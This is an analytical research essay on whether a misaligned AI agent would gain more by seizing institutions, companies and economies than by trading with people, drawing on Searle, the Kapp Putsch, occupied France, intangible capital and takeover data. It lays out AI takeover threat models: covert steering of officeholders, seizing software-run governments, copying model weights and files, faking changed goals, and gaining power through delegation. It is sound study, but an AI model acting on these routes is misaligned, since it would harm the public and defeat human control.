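Redwood Research sees people's difficulty in making credible promises as the main obstacle to deals with AI systems. Its *Being honest with AIs* attributes this difficulty partly to people's control over much of what a system remembers and is told. A larger offer can make up for some doubt. If a system would accept a guaranteed payment of 10 but thinks the developer is only 50 per cent likely to pay, the developer has to offer 20. But an implausibly large offer may itself arouse suspicion, and a record of keeping small promises would probably help more. Developers who routinely lied to AI systems would destroy their credibility with those systems, which is a specific asset.

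The system's promises are also hard to believe. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that earlier work underestimated this problem. Developers can check some things immediately, such as evidence that a system has been hiding its aims, but they may not know for years whether it has kept a promise not to seize power. A promise made in one conversation also has to bind the model in every other conversation. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the deal, or adding a summary of the deal to its later instructions.

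*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, considers a bigger bargain, in which people let an AI system become superintelligent in return for a share of the universe's resources. It argues that the system would break the deal because it probably wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake. The reputation model also predicts this, since a system that no longer needs anyone's trust loses nothing by breaking the deal. Redwood Research's deals are less exposed to this problem because they are with systems that expect more capable successors to replace them. Such a system gets its payment only if people stay in control, so it has a reason to help them do so.

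Bostrom suggested that an agent could be trustworthy even when it no longer needs trust if it adopted a final goal of honouring its earlier commitments and let others verify that it had this goal. The agent would then keep its word even at δ = 0. This is one of his exceptions to the rule that agents will protect their existing goals, because an agent nobody trusts may miss out on valuable deals.

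A change in an agent's goals is hard to verify, and an agent that convincingly faked one would get the same deals as an agent that had really changed, yet could still break its promises. If people could read an agent's goals reliably, they would no longer need to judge it by its past. They could trust an exact copy of a trusted agent at once, and a newcomer without years of good conduct. This would only help agents that had really given up the option of betraying that trust.

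*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that credible commitments can enable extortion as well as cooperation. If an agent could prove that it would honour any commitment it made, it could commit to cutting off a city's power unless the city paid, and the city would know that it was not bluffing.

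## Offices, legal rights and money

An AI agent that extorted money from a city would still need somebody to accept that money in exchange for chips or electricity. Money works only because people accept it, and the same is true of a judge's authority and a company's title to its land. All three depend on other people's attitudes, as trust does, but they don't require people to think well of whoever holds them, so someone may pay a fine even if they think the judge is incompetent.

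### What makes a banknote money

The philosopher John Searle, in *Language, Social Ontology and Political Power*, distinguished brute facts from institutional facts. It is a brute fact that the Earth is 93 million miles from the Sun, which would be true even if people had never existed. It is an institutional fact that a certain piece of paper is a ten-dollar bill. Institutional facts come from rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, this paper counts as money in the United States, and this woman counts as a judge in this court. A later article, *Status functions and institutional facts* (Searle 2015), compares a banknote with a knife. The knife's physical structure enables it to cut, but the banknote's physical structure doesn't enable it to buy anything.

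An accepted status gives its holder rights and other people duties. Searle's example was the head of his university department. If she asked him to join a committee, he had a reason to do so because she was the head, even if committees bored him and nobody would punish him for refusing. He contrasted this with an occupying army. The inhabitants may follow its orders out of fear or prudence, but they have no reason to obey once the soldiers are out of sight.

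Institutional facts also depend on one another. Larue (2022) points out in *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics* that a dollar bill could not exist without the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury. Similarly, a contract to deliver goods depends on rules about who owns them. An agent that wrecked one institution might therefore lose the use of several others.

Hindriks and Guala explain institutions partly as equilibria, patterns of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning while everyone else keeps to them. Suppose a ministry has 100 officials, and each will work for a new minister only if she expects at least 60 of the others to do the same. It is then stable for all of them to work for the minister or for none of them to. On this account, an agent that wanted to run the ministry would only have to convince each official that the others had given in. In a 2015 reply, Searle objected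 that obligations don't work like this, since someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it whether or not other people keep theirs. If he is right about most officials, a false rumour that the others had given in would not be enough. But he also admitted that many people recognise their obligations and ignore them.

### When money stops being general

Money, like energy, keeps its value when somebody steals it, but it is useful to different holders and for different purposes only while the institutions behind it work. If every government collapsed, electricity would still run a motor, but a bank balance would be only a computer record, and it might no longer be accessible.

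A thief can take money from a shop without affecting the institutions that give money its value, but might not be able to rob a central bank without affecting them. An agent that broke into the central bank's computers could give itself any balance, but that balance would be money only as long as other banks kept honouring it.

Suppose an agent has an amount of money M and can seize a further amount X, and that p is the chance that money still works afterwards. Seizing it pays if:

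p × (M + X) > M

If M is 100 and X is 50, p has to be above two-thirds. At p = 0.6 the agent would expect to end up with 90, less than it had at the start.

This only weakly restrains an agent determined to use force, because the agent can spend its money first. If it turns the 100 into chips and power stations that it can defend on its own, M falls to zero, and the seizure is worthwhile if the agent has any chance of keeping what it takes. Money's dependence on institutions therefore protects those institutions from rich agents that expect to stay rich, but hardly protects them from agents that no longer need to buy anything.

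### Three ways to control an office

An agent could hold an office under rules that people accept, control its building and equipment by force, or secretly steer the lawful officeholder. Searle's account suggests how much of the office's power the agent would get in each case.

| | Holding the office by accepted rules | Controlling its machinery by force | Steering its holder unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
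| Courts | Officials carry out rulings | The agent can lock people up, but judges may not recognise its orders | Rulings stand until somebody exposes the influence |
| Contracts | Others rely on them because courts will enforce them | Others rely on them only as far as they expect the agent to enforce or honour them | They bind as usual, though a court might later cancel them |
| Taxes | Most people pay without a visit from a collector | The agent gets what its forces can find | They come in as usual, and the holder spends them as the agent wishes |
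| Payments | Banks carry out instructions | The agent can take cash and goods, but banks may refuse to pay | Banks carry out any instruction the holder could lawfully give |

Secretly controlling an office preserves nearly all of its value, as it does when someone quietly takes over a trusted firm's name. But secret control has limits that open control doesn't. An agent that steers a judge can decide cases but can't raise taxes, because the judge lacks that power, and it has to keep her cooperating or unaware.

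Force and acceptance are harder to separate than they look in the table. Searle argued that all political power comes from below, even in dictatorships, and that Hitler and Stalin had to maintain acceptance constantly through rewards, punishments and terror. Larue complains that Searle never explains exactly how a community comes to recognise something as an institution. A clerk who processes tax forms for a usurper out of fear may produce the same revenue as one who thinks him legitimate. Force can therefore secure some of what acceptance provides, but the usurper has to keep watching the clerk.

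### Berlin in 1918 and 1920

Twice in 16 months, the German civil service had to decide whether to serve new rulers. In November 1918 a revolution ended the monarchy, and senior officials who had sworn an oath to the Kaiser stayed in their posts under the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert. In March 1920 a brigade of right-wing troops marched into Berlin, and Wolfgang Kapp, who ran a group of agricultural banks, proclaimed himself chancellor. Most senior officials refused to serve him.

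In *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (1966), Brecht described the morning of the putsch at the Chancellery, where he was a civil servant. He remembered how bare the revolutionaries' first decrees had looked in 1918 without an official stamp, so before Kapp arrived he put all the Chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat. Later a man came in with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked whether he was willing to work for the chancellor. Brecht replied that he already did. The man pointed out that Brecht had also changed masters in 1918. Brecht answered that the lawful chancellor then, Prince Max, had told officials to work for Ebert, and that Ebert had given no such instruction about Kapp, and he left with the stamps.

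Kapp had the building and soldiers to hold it, but he couldn't get money. The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, refused to make payments to him, according to GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents. Trade unions called a general strike that cut off Berlin's electricity, gas and water. He gave up on 17 March, four days after he began.

Kapp's papers, like his orders, were not accepted everywhere. Another official, Otto Meissner, left Berlin by car with letters of recommendation from both sides and showed whichever one suited the people who stopped him. This worked until he handed the Kapp letter to a group of Communists, who let him go only after long discussions.

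Brecht was describing his own good conduct 46 years later, and he gave officials only part of the credit. He attributed the plot's collapse equally to its shallowness and the workers' resistance. The episode can't show that officials' refusal alone would have defeated a usurper who was better prepared or could wait out a strike.

Brecht noted that officials faced a different dilemma under Papen and Hitler, in 1932 and 1933, because the constitutional President had appointed the new chancellors. Most ministry officials followed the President, as they had in 1920, so Hitler gained the machinery of government that Kapp had been denied. His government dismissed Brecht within days. Officials' acceptance of a chancellor depended on how he had gained the office, and it gave no protection against what he meant to do with it.

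### Baldwin and Art on the uses of force

Political scientists have argued about a more general version of Kapp's difficulty. They call power fungible if a state that has it for one purpose can readily use it for others, as people use money. In 1979, David Baldwin argued in *Power Analysis and World Politics* that power mostly isn't fungible. He thought it made little sense to call something a source of power without specifying who was trying to get whom to do what.

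Baldwin's best example is the *Pueblo*, an American naval ship that North Korea captured in 1968. Nuclear-armed bombers might help the United States deter a nuclear attack, but they might be no help in rescuing a ship at short notice. Observers who were surprised by such failures tended to say that a strong country had played its cards badly. Baldwin thought the country was more like a player with an excellent bridge hand in a game of poker. A source of power could even become a handicap. For example, a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would certainly lose.

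In contrast, Robert Art (1996), in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, held that military force helps a state across many issues. Protection is probably the best example supporting his view. A government that relies on another country's troops for its defence has a reason to make concessions to that country on trade or exchange rates, even if nobody mentions the troops.

The disagreement is partly about degree. Baldwin accepted that some sources of power were more fungible than others, and he ranked a reputation for credible threats or promises near the top, along with money, time and information. But he thought money was far more fungible than the rest. The owner of an oilfield can easily exchange it for a factory, but a country can't exchange its nuclear deterrent for leadership of the developing world.

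In the economists' terms, Baldwin was saying military power is a specific asset, tied to particular uses and targets. The example of protection is consistent with this, because the protected country wants the troops there and could ask them to leave. It shows that force achieves more when the people it affects accept it. An AI agent with enough drones to defend its data centres might get concessions from a government that wanted the same drones to guard its borders, but it would have more trouble using them to make a hostile population obey its courts.

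That difficulty matters less to an agent that needs only things it can get through threats, such as ore or payments. Searle also argued that governments need a near monopoly on armed violence to maintain money and property. An agent that could defeat every army would have one of the things a government needs, though Kapp's four days in power suggest that it might achieve little without the others.

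### Position gained by delegation

An AI system may not have to seize an office if people give it the office's work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their economies, cultures and governments without any AI system planning a takeover. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would lose business to companies that let AI systems decide. Governments would fear falling behind one another, and would like AI administrators that never tire and, if properly controlled, don't build their own power bases. Politicians might still pass laws while relying on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean.

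A mild version of this happened at the software company that He and colleagues studied. AI tools multiplied the number of code changes until there were more than people could review, so the company came to rely less on human reviewers. It gave up some of their authority without anyone taking it by force.

A position gained in this way can keep nearly all its value. If a company authorises an AI system to buy steel, courts will enforce the contracts and banks will make the payments, because the contracts and payments are the company's. Suppose an office is worth 100 to someone who holds it by accepted rules and 10 to someone who seizes it, so τ is 0.1. Suppose also that an agent discounts future value by 10 per cent a year. If it was sure of success either way, it would do better to wait up to 21 years for a lawful appointment than to seize the office today. Specificity thus gives the agent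 equally strong reasons to avoid violence and to make itself useful until people put it in charge.

Delegated authority can be used openly only in ways people accept. If the purchasing system openly ordered a million tonnes of steel for its own paperclips, the company would try to cancel the order and would switch the system off. Until people give it more discretion, a system with aims its employers would reject can pursue them only in ways nobody notices, like someone who secretly steers an office. And since an institution's power lasts only while people accept it, they could in principle take back whatever they had delegated.

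Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would manage to. They think governments have served people tolerably well largely because governments needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. They point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them, and expect the same of a state that lived on taxes from AI companies. The comparison is reasonable but imperfect, because even an oil state needs people to staff its police and ministries, and nobody has yet observed a state that could do without them.

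*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress in AI. If progress stalled while AI systems still needed people to check their work or repair their machines, those people would keep some of the leverage that Berlin's officials had. A long enough interruption might also give governments time to decide which jobs to reserve for people.

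Delegation could also make violent seizure more rewarding later on. Kapp failed partly because he needed clerks, bankers and power-station workers who could refuse. If software did their jobs and obeyed whoever controlled the passwords, a usurper, whether a person or an AI agent, would get a working government along with the building. In the earlier example, if automation raised τ from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent would do better to seize the office if a lawful appointment were more than six years away.

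Much would depend on how people designed the software. A payments system could refuse instructions from anyone who had not come to office lawfully, as the Reichsbank did, and threats of violence would not work on it. But Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments will find AI administrators attractive partly because they don't challenge authority out of personal conviction, and a government that buys them for that reason is unlikely to ask for one that would challenge it as Brecht did.

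## Intangible capital and what survives a change of control

A change of control is the passing of an asset or organisation to a new controller, by sale, by law or by force. Many companies, like an automated government, depend on software that would work for whoever controlled it. How much of a company survives a change of control depends largely on how much of its value lies in things that can be stored on a disk, such as software, rather than in things that can't, such as its engineers' habits of working together.

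### What counts as intangible capital

Intangible capital consists of long-lived productive assets without physical form, such as software, designs, brands and ways of organising work. The economists Corrado, Hulten and Sichel argued in the 2000s that spending on such assets is investment if it is meant to pay off in later years, just as spending on machines is. They sorted the assets into three groups:

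- Computerised information, which covers software and databases.
- Innovative property, which includes the results of research and development (R&D), designs, and artistic works such as films.
- Economic competencies, which include brands, staff training and organisational capital, meaning a firm's ways of managing and coordinating its work.

WIPO's *World Intangible Investment Highlights* (2026), a yearly report from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, is based on their framework. The second column of the table below gives the report's estimates for the main types of asset. The other two columns roughly separate what somebody could copy from what remains in people's knowledge and habits.

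| Asset | Share of intangible investment, 2023 | What a copy would include | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational capital | Over 30% | Manuals, charts | Routines, knowing whom to ask |
| R&D | Nearly 21% | Formulas, test results | Researchers' sense of what to try next |
| Software and databases | About 18% | Nearly everything | Knowledge of the quirks |
| Brands | About 15% | Names, logos | Customers' confidence |
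| Design | 11% | Drawings | Designers' taste |

Software, R&D and design make up about half of intangible investment, so very roughly half of it goes into things that somebody could mostly copy. But these are shares of a year's spending, which may differ from shares of value. A laboratory's results may also be hard to use without the researchers who produced them.

In the 29 economies that WIPO covers, intangible investment passed $10 trillion in 2025. It came to 12.8 per cent of GDP, compared with 11.8 per cent for tangible investment such as buildings and machines. Since 2008, intangible investment has grown by 3.5 per cent a year after inflation, and tangible investment by about 1 per cent. The United States spends 15.6 per cent of GDP on intangibles and 10.3 per cent on tangibles. India and Japan still spend more on tangibles, and WIPO has no figures yet for China.

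Official national accounts count R&D and software as investment but most spending on organisation, brands, design and training as a running cost, so they leave out about 62 per cent of intangible investment. Without that part, intangible investment in 2025 would be about 5 per cent of GDP, less than half of tangible investment. The claim that intangibles have overtaken tangibles therefore depends on estimates of, for example, what share of their time managers spend building lasting routines. Payne-Mann and Sloan faced the same difficulty when they estimated what companies spend on their own intangibles.

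AI is also increasing tangible investment. WIPO attributes much of the recent recovery in this investment to data centres, chips and power systems. For now, developing AI takes large amounts of the general resources that the convergence thesis is about, even though an AI model is almost purely intangible.

### Scalability, sunk cost, spillovers and synergies

Jonathan Haskel and Stian Westlake's *Capitalism without Capital* (2017) describes four properties that tend to set intangible assets apart from physical ones.

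Intangible assets are scalable, because a firm can use them in many places at once. A restaurant chain can run the same booking program in ten branches or ten thousand, whereas each kitchen needs its own oven. The costs of intangibles are often sunk, meaning the firm can't get its money back by selling the assets, and their low recovery rates in bankruptcy are consistent with this. Intangibles also have spillovers, since other firms can often benefit from them without paying, as phone makers did when they imitated the iPhone. Finally, they have synergies, meaning they are worth more together than apart. A delivery firm's route-planning program is more useful with ten years of traffic records, and more useful still if the drivers trust it enough to follow its directions.

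Scalability and spillovers help someone who wants to copy an asset. An AI agent that copied the delivery firm's program could use it on any number of lorries. As with machines, a low resale value doesn't matter to an agent that wants the program for its own use.

Synergies may give the owner some protection. If the program is nearly useless without the drivers' cooperation, an agent that takes only the program gets little, so it has a reason to keep the cooperation of people whose skills and goodwill it needs. But synergies can also give an agent a reason to take more. Once it has the program, the traffic records become more valuable to it, so synergies between copyable assets encourage it to copy all of them.

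### Where the 90 per cent figure comes from

Intangible assets are often said to make up about 90 per cent of the value of large US companies. The figure comes from Ocean Tomo, a firm that specialises in intellectual property. For companies in the S&P 500 share index, it calculated a share of 17 per cent in 1975, 79 per cent in 2005 and about 92 per cent at the end of 2025. The method is a subtraction:

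intangible value = stock market value − net tangible assets

The result is a residual. It includes everything that makes a company's shares worth more than the tangible assets in its accounts, and software, brands and skilled teams are only some of the possible reasons:

- Investors may be unusually optimistic, or willing to pay more for the same future profits.
- The company may have little competition. The extra profit raises its share price even if its products and staff are ordinary.
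- Accounts often record land and buildings at their original cost, less depreciation. If a company bought a city block cheaply in 1960, much of what the block is worth today may count as intangible.
- "Net" usually means after subtracting debts, so borrowing can raise the intangible share. Suppose a company has machines worth $100 million and intangibles worth $40 million. Without debt, its shares are worth $140 million and the intangible share is 29 per cent. If it borrowed $60 million to buy the machines, its shares are worth $80 million, its net tangible assets are $40 million, and the intangible share is 50 per cent.

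Share prices can also move the figure quickly. A company with a market value of $100 billion and net tangible assets of $8 billion has an intangible share of 92 per cent. If its share price halves, the intangible share falls to 84 per cent and $50 billion of intangible value disappears, even if the company's software, patents and staff haven't changed.

Denmark's intangible share fell from 82 per cent in 2024 to 67 per cent in 2025, largely because the drug maker Novo Nordisk lost two-thirds of its value, according to The Armchair Trader's *Intangible assets reaching record valuation levels says Brand Finance*. Part of the drop probably reflected a real loss, since competitors were catching up with the company's weight-loss drug Ozempic. But a residual doesn't show how much of the drop came from a weaker brand and how much from gloomier investors. Worldwide, the value of corporate intangibles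 grew by 23 per cent in 2025, and WIPO's *The value of corporate intangible assets worldwide* attributes the long-term growth in this value partly to rising market valuations.

The 92 per cent therefore doesn't measure how much of a company an AI agent could copy or how much would be lost if it took over. The residual combines code that would survive almost any change of control, teams that might resign the next day, and patents, whose value to their owner depends on courts that enforce them.

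### Who leaves after an agreed takeover

Takeovers agreed to by both companies' owners are among the least disruptive changes of control, and economists have good records of what happens to the staff. Buyers often want young high-tech companies mainly for their staff. *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) used US census data to follow 230,000 employees of 3,700 such companies acquired between 1990 and 2011.

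People often leave new jobs, so Kim compared the acquired employees with 1.6 million people whom the same buyers had hired in the ordinary way in the year of the takeover, matching the two groups by earnings, age and gender. In the first year afterwards, 34 per cent of the acquired employees left, compared with 12 per cent of the ordinary hires. The takeover can therefore account for about 22 of the 34 percentage points. The gap became much smaller in later years.

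The 34 per cent figure leaves out the roughly one in ten acquired employees who never properly started work for the buyer. Some may have refused to join, and the buyer may not have wanted others. Kim's data don't distinguish resignations from dismissals among later departures either. But acquired employees who left were about as likely to become unemployed as ordinary hires who left, which suggests that mass dismissals don't explain the gap.

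Kim's explanation is that the ordinary hires had chosen their employer and most acquired employees hadn't. To test this, he rated each company by how often its former staff had moved to young firms rather than established ones. Acquired employees were much more likely to leave if the buyer scored lower than their old company. The same mismatch had no significant effect on whether ordinary hires left, presumably because they knew what they were joining.

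Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, also found much higher turnover among acquired staff, using more than 30 million CVs and two decades of takeovers of venture-backed companies. But buyers can reduce the losses. In the published version of his study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, Kim (2024) found a smaller gap in turnover where employees had been with the start-up for longer, where its founders stayed, and where the buyer kept it as a separate unit. These conditions leave existing working relationships mostly undisturbed.

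Departures can cost more than the leavers' own work. If each member of a four-person team has a 66 per cent chance of staying for the first year, and they decide independently, the chance that the whole team stays is:

0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66 ≈ 19%

For ordinary hires, who each have an 88 per cent chance of staying, the chance that the whole team stays would be about 60 per cent. Colleagues tend to leave together, so the share of teams that survive intact is probably higher than this, while other teams lose nearly everyone. Kim (2024), in *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition*, cites research on inventors who patented together. After the unexpected loss of one, the performance of the rest suffered a large and lasting decline. Leavers may also take value to competitors, as Kim notes that many start new companies, some of which compete with the buyer.

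Company accounts record such losses poorly. Suppose a buyer pays $100 million for a company and records $60 million of that as other assets and $40 million as goodwill. If the best engineers then leave and the business is worth only $75 million, the buyer has to write down the goodwill by $25 million. But it would make the same write-down if it had simply paid too much, or if demand for the product had collapsed. A goodwill write-down is therefore weak evidence that the takeover itself destroyed anything.

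### Meta and Scale AI

Customers can leave too, even when the new investor has no formal control. Scale AI supplies AI developers with training data that people have written or labelled. In June 2025 Meta, a social media company that also develops AI models, paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale, valuing it at $29 billion, about twice its previous valuation. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work and took about ten employees with him.

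Within days, Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) reported that Google planned to cut ties with Scale. An unnamed source said Google had intended to pay Scale about $200 million that year, equal to nearly a quarter of Scale's 2024 revenue. Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were reportedly backing away too. Customers often showed Scale proprietary data and prototype products to get their data labelled, and they now feared that Meta, one of their main rivals, would learn their research plans.

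OpenAI's withdrawal is weaker evidence. Its finance chief said just after the deal that it would keep working with Scale. Days later, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that it was ending the work. A spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI had begun winding the work down before the deal because it needed more specialised data than Scale could provide. Google had also been looking for other suppliers for more than a year. The deal probably turned a gradual move away from Scale into a sudden one.

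In July Scale laid off 200 people, about 14 per cent of its staff. According to Outlook Business (2025), its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, partly attributed the layoffs to changes in market demand, after clients including OpenAI and Google had cut back. In November CNBC's *Scale AI’s life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025) reported that Scale's website didn't list OpenAI, Google or xAI as customers. But Scale's finance chief said that it still worked with all the major AI developers and that its data business had grown every month since the deal.

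Scale's revenue held up better than the first reports suggested. The company told Forbes that revenue was just under $1 billion in 2025, up from $870 million in 2024 (*Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal*, 2026). Scale AI's *Scale's Next Era* (2026) claims that the data business did best in the second half of 2025, after the deal. These are the company's own figures, and they don't separate Meta's orders from other customers'. A spokesperson had told CNBC that 2024 revenue was already close to $1 billion, which would mean revenue hardly grew in 2025.

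How much revenue the deal cost Scale depends on what would have happened without it. Scale had projected $2 billion for 2025. If that was realistic, the deal cost it about half of that, but if Google and OpenAI were leaving anyway, the deal may have cost it very little.

The company has since relied more on building AI applications for businesses and governments. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, reported that this work was on course to overtake the data business within 18 months. Scale AI (2026) said in July that it still supplied many of the leading AI developers. In December, Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) named Ernst & Young, the Mayo Clinic, the US Department of Defense and Meta as clients, of which only Meta was a leading AI developer.

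Scale's network of trained workers was a fairly general asset, since it could label data for whoever paid. Scale's neutrality was a specific asset, valuable only as long as competing customers believed in it. Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, and a Scale spokesperson told CNBC that the two companies' products weren't integrated. But Wang is both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer, so Meta's rivals could reasonably worry about Scale's neutrality.

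Meta's investment may have made sense despite the damage to Scale's neutrality. CNBC described it as primarily a way to hire Wang and a few of his colleagues. If so, Meta could get what it wanted even if every rival stopped buying from Scale. An AI agent that wanted only one part of a company might also be willing to let the rest lose value, though a shareholder with $14.3 billion invested has more reason to care about that loss than an agent that paid nothing.

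### Agreed sales and seizures

Companies would probably lose more intangible capital if an AI agent seized them than they do in agreed takeovers. In a sale, the seller hands over passwords and explains how things work, and the buyer can pay people to stay. Contracts for acquired start-up staff commonly include shares that they receive in full only after three or four years. A third of the acquired employees in Kim's study left in the first year even though such incentives were common. If people leave partly because they didn't choose their new employer, a seizure should make more of them want to go.

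Agreed takeovers are an imperfect guide. Some owners sell because the company is already in trouble, so it might have lost staff and customers anyway. Some buyers deliberately close or reorganise what they have bought, but an agent that wanted the company to keep working would avoid this. An agent could also use threats to stop people from leaving, although it would then have to monitor the quality of their work.

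How much these human losses matter depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ). Suppose a CES function, like the one for energy and trust, gives equal weight to a company's copyable assets and its people's contribution. Both start at 1, so output is 1 too. The copyable assets survive in full. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that the people's contribution falls to 0.7 after an agreed sale and to 0.1 after a seizure. Output afterwards is then the surviving share (τ):

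| σ | τ after an agreed sale | τ after a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.43 |

Whether software can replace people makes little difference after a sale, because most of what they contribute is still there, but it makes a large difference after a seizure. The agent could then restore the original output at σ = 2 by running nearly three times as much of the copied software, but at σ = 0.5 no amount of software would bring τ above 0.2.

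### When the copyable part is enough

Asset specificity hardly restrains an agent that wants information rather than a working company, because a stolen file works as well as a purchased one. A copy of a drug's formula, a chip design or a set of medical records gives such an agent nearly everything it wanted. It can take the copy without persuading employees to stay, and perhaps without anyone noticing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also looking for information and had no use for the company itself.

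AI models are an extreme example of intangible capital that can survive a change of control. A trained model's parameters may have taken years of research to produce, but an agent with a copy and enough chips could run the model at once. It wouldn't need the original researchers unless it wanted to improve the model and couldn't do so itself.

Copied files go out of date. A database of customers' addresses becomes less accurate every month, and software needs repairs when the systems around it change. An agent that can't make these updates itself has a reason to keep the company running so that it can copy the files again later. This protects the company for as long as the agent depends on the updates.

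A capable agent might also have less reason to steal code than the code's usefulness suggests. If the agent could write an equivalent program in an afternoon, stealing a copy would save it only a few hours. It would gain more from stealing information it couldn't work out for itself, such as the results of a ten-year medical trial. Stolen files still wouldn't give it resources that files can't contain, such as patients willing to join the next trial.

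What can be stored in a file is changing. WIPO expects some of AI's largest effects on intangibles to be in organisational capital, as firms rebuild their processes and management around AI. If a hospital trains an AI system on its senior nurses' decisions about which patient gets the next free bed, part of the nurses' judgement is stored in a file. Someone who copied the file could use it in another hospital, to the extent that the two hospitals were alike.

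## When taking pays less than trading

An AI agent that wanted a working hospital, not just copies of its files, could seize it or make a deal with the people who run it. The better choice for the agent depends on how much of the hospital would still work after a seizure, what the agent would use up or lose in seizing it, and what the agent could get through a deal.

The same comparison applies to a whole economy. Suppose an economy is worth V in its present hands, a share τ of that value survives a seizure, and the seizure costs the agent c. Trade would give the agent a share s of V, after subtracting whatever it provides in return. Taking then pays only if:

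τV − c > sV

Suppose V is 100. General resources such as steel and fuel make up 30 of this, and 90 per cent of their value survives taking. Specific assets such as experienced teams and customers' trust make up the other 70, and only 10 per cent of their value survives. The agent keeps 27 + 7 = 34, so τ for the whole economy is 0.34. If s is 0.3, trade gives the agent 30. Taking yields 34 − c, so the agent does better to trade if c is 10, when taking yields 24, but better to take if c is 2, when it yields 32.

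With these invented numbers, the agent trades if seizure would cost it more than 4. A small risk of failure can also make it choose trade. If the attempt has a 10 per cent chance of leaving it with neither the economy nor the trade, the expected yield of seizure at c = 2 falls to 0.9 × 34 − 2 = 28.6, which is less than the yield from trade.

Even the profitable seizure destroys 66 of the 100. If people gave the agent 33 and kept 67, both sides would do better than after a seizure. A deal like this exists whenever taking wastes anything, but the two sides may not agree on it. The agent may doubt that people will keep paying, people may doubt that it will settle for 33, and some of what it wants may not be for sale. Such a deal is also closer to tribute than to trade if people pay only because the agent could rob them.

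### Cheap substitutes and partial theft

Trade is worth no more to the agent than the cost of replacing the people it trades with. If it could spend 12 on machines that would provide everything it now gets from them, it would lose 12 by ending the trade, not 30.

| Cost of seizing | Cost of replacing the partner | Net yield of taking | Loss from ending trade | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
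| 10 | Over 30 | 24 | 30 | Trade |
| 2 | Over 30 | 32 | 30 | Take |
| 10 | 12 | 24 | 12 | Take |

Patience matters too, because the gains from trade arrive gradually. The 30 could be the present value of 3 a year, starting now, to an agent that gives each year 90 per cent of the weight of the year before. If the agent gave each year only 80 per cent, the same gains would be worth 15. It would then prefer to seize the economy even at c = 10, provided it could immediately use what it took.

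The agent could also take only the steel and fuel and keep trading for what the specific assets produce. If the theft cost 2, the agent would net 25 from it and, at the old rate, get 0.3 × 70 = 21 from trade. The total of 46 is more than it would get by taking everything or taking nothing.

People who have lost their fuel may refuse to deal with the agent that took it, and experienced teams produce little without steel and power. But the agent needs only slightly more than 5 from later trade to beat the 30 it would get by dealing honestly, so these obstacles would have to be severe to make taking pay less than trading.

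### What Germany took from occupied France

Military occupations are the nearest thing to evidence about seizing whole economies. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, the political scientist Peter Liberman (1996) argued that ruthless occupiers can profit from an advanced country by repressing opposition and compelling the defeated society to collaborate. He was disputing a once-common view that strikes, sabotage and rebellion would make such a country cost more to hold than it yielded. His cases included German occupations in both world wars, Japan's empire and the Soviet Union's dealings with Eastern Europe.

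France is the best measured case. After the armistice of June 1940, Germany charged France 400 million francs a day for the cost of occupying it, far more than the occupation actually cost. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, compared the payments with the size of the French economy:

| Year | Payments (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
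|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

Adjusted for inflation, the total was 111 per cent of France's 1939 GDP. Germany's reparations after the First World War came to 83 per cent of a year's GDP, and Germany borrowed more abroad in those years than it repaid. The French figure may be somewhat too high, because official prices probably understate inflation, but it also leaves out loot and the work of French people in Germany.

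Germany got most of this wealth without dismantling the French economy. There was a wave of looting in 1940, but everything looted during the war was worth only about a third as much as the payments. The Vichy government raised the money in roughly equal parts from taxes, bonds and newly created francs. The Germans then spent it on French goods, at an exchange rate that overvalued the mark by about half.

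The Germans had a central bank that would pay them, which Kapp had lacked in Berlin. Vichy's ministers cooperated partly because they expected direct German rule to be worse. Occhino and colleagues conclude that this collaboration kept the cost of extraction quite low. In the condition, it lowered c and kept τ high. *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008), the published version of the study, concludes that the payments were probably the most a victor can extract while leaving a state intact (quoted in The Wilson Quarterly, 2008).

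German officials disagreed about how much to leave in France. Fritz Sauckel, who ran labour recruitment, wanted to move French workers to Germany. By the autumn of 1943 about 1.4 million French civilians and prisoners of war were working there, which reduced the French labour force by about a tenth. Albert Speer, the munitions minister, couldn't get the extra output he needed from French factories while Sauckel was removing their staff, so he set up protected plants whose workers were exempt from the labour draft. The draft also drove many Frenchmen into the resistance. A worker was a fairly general resource who could be useful in either country, but removing him made his old factory less productive.

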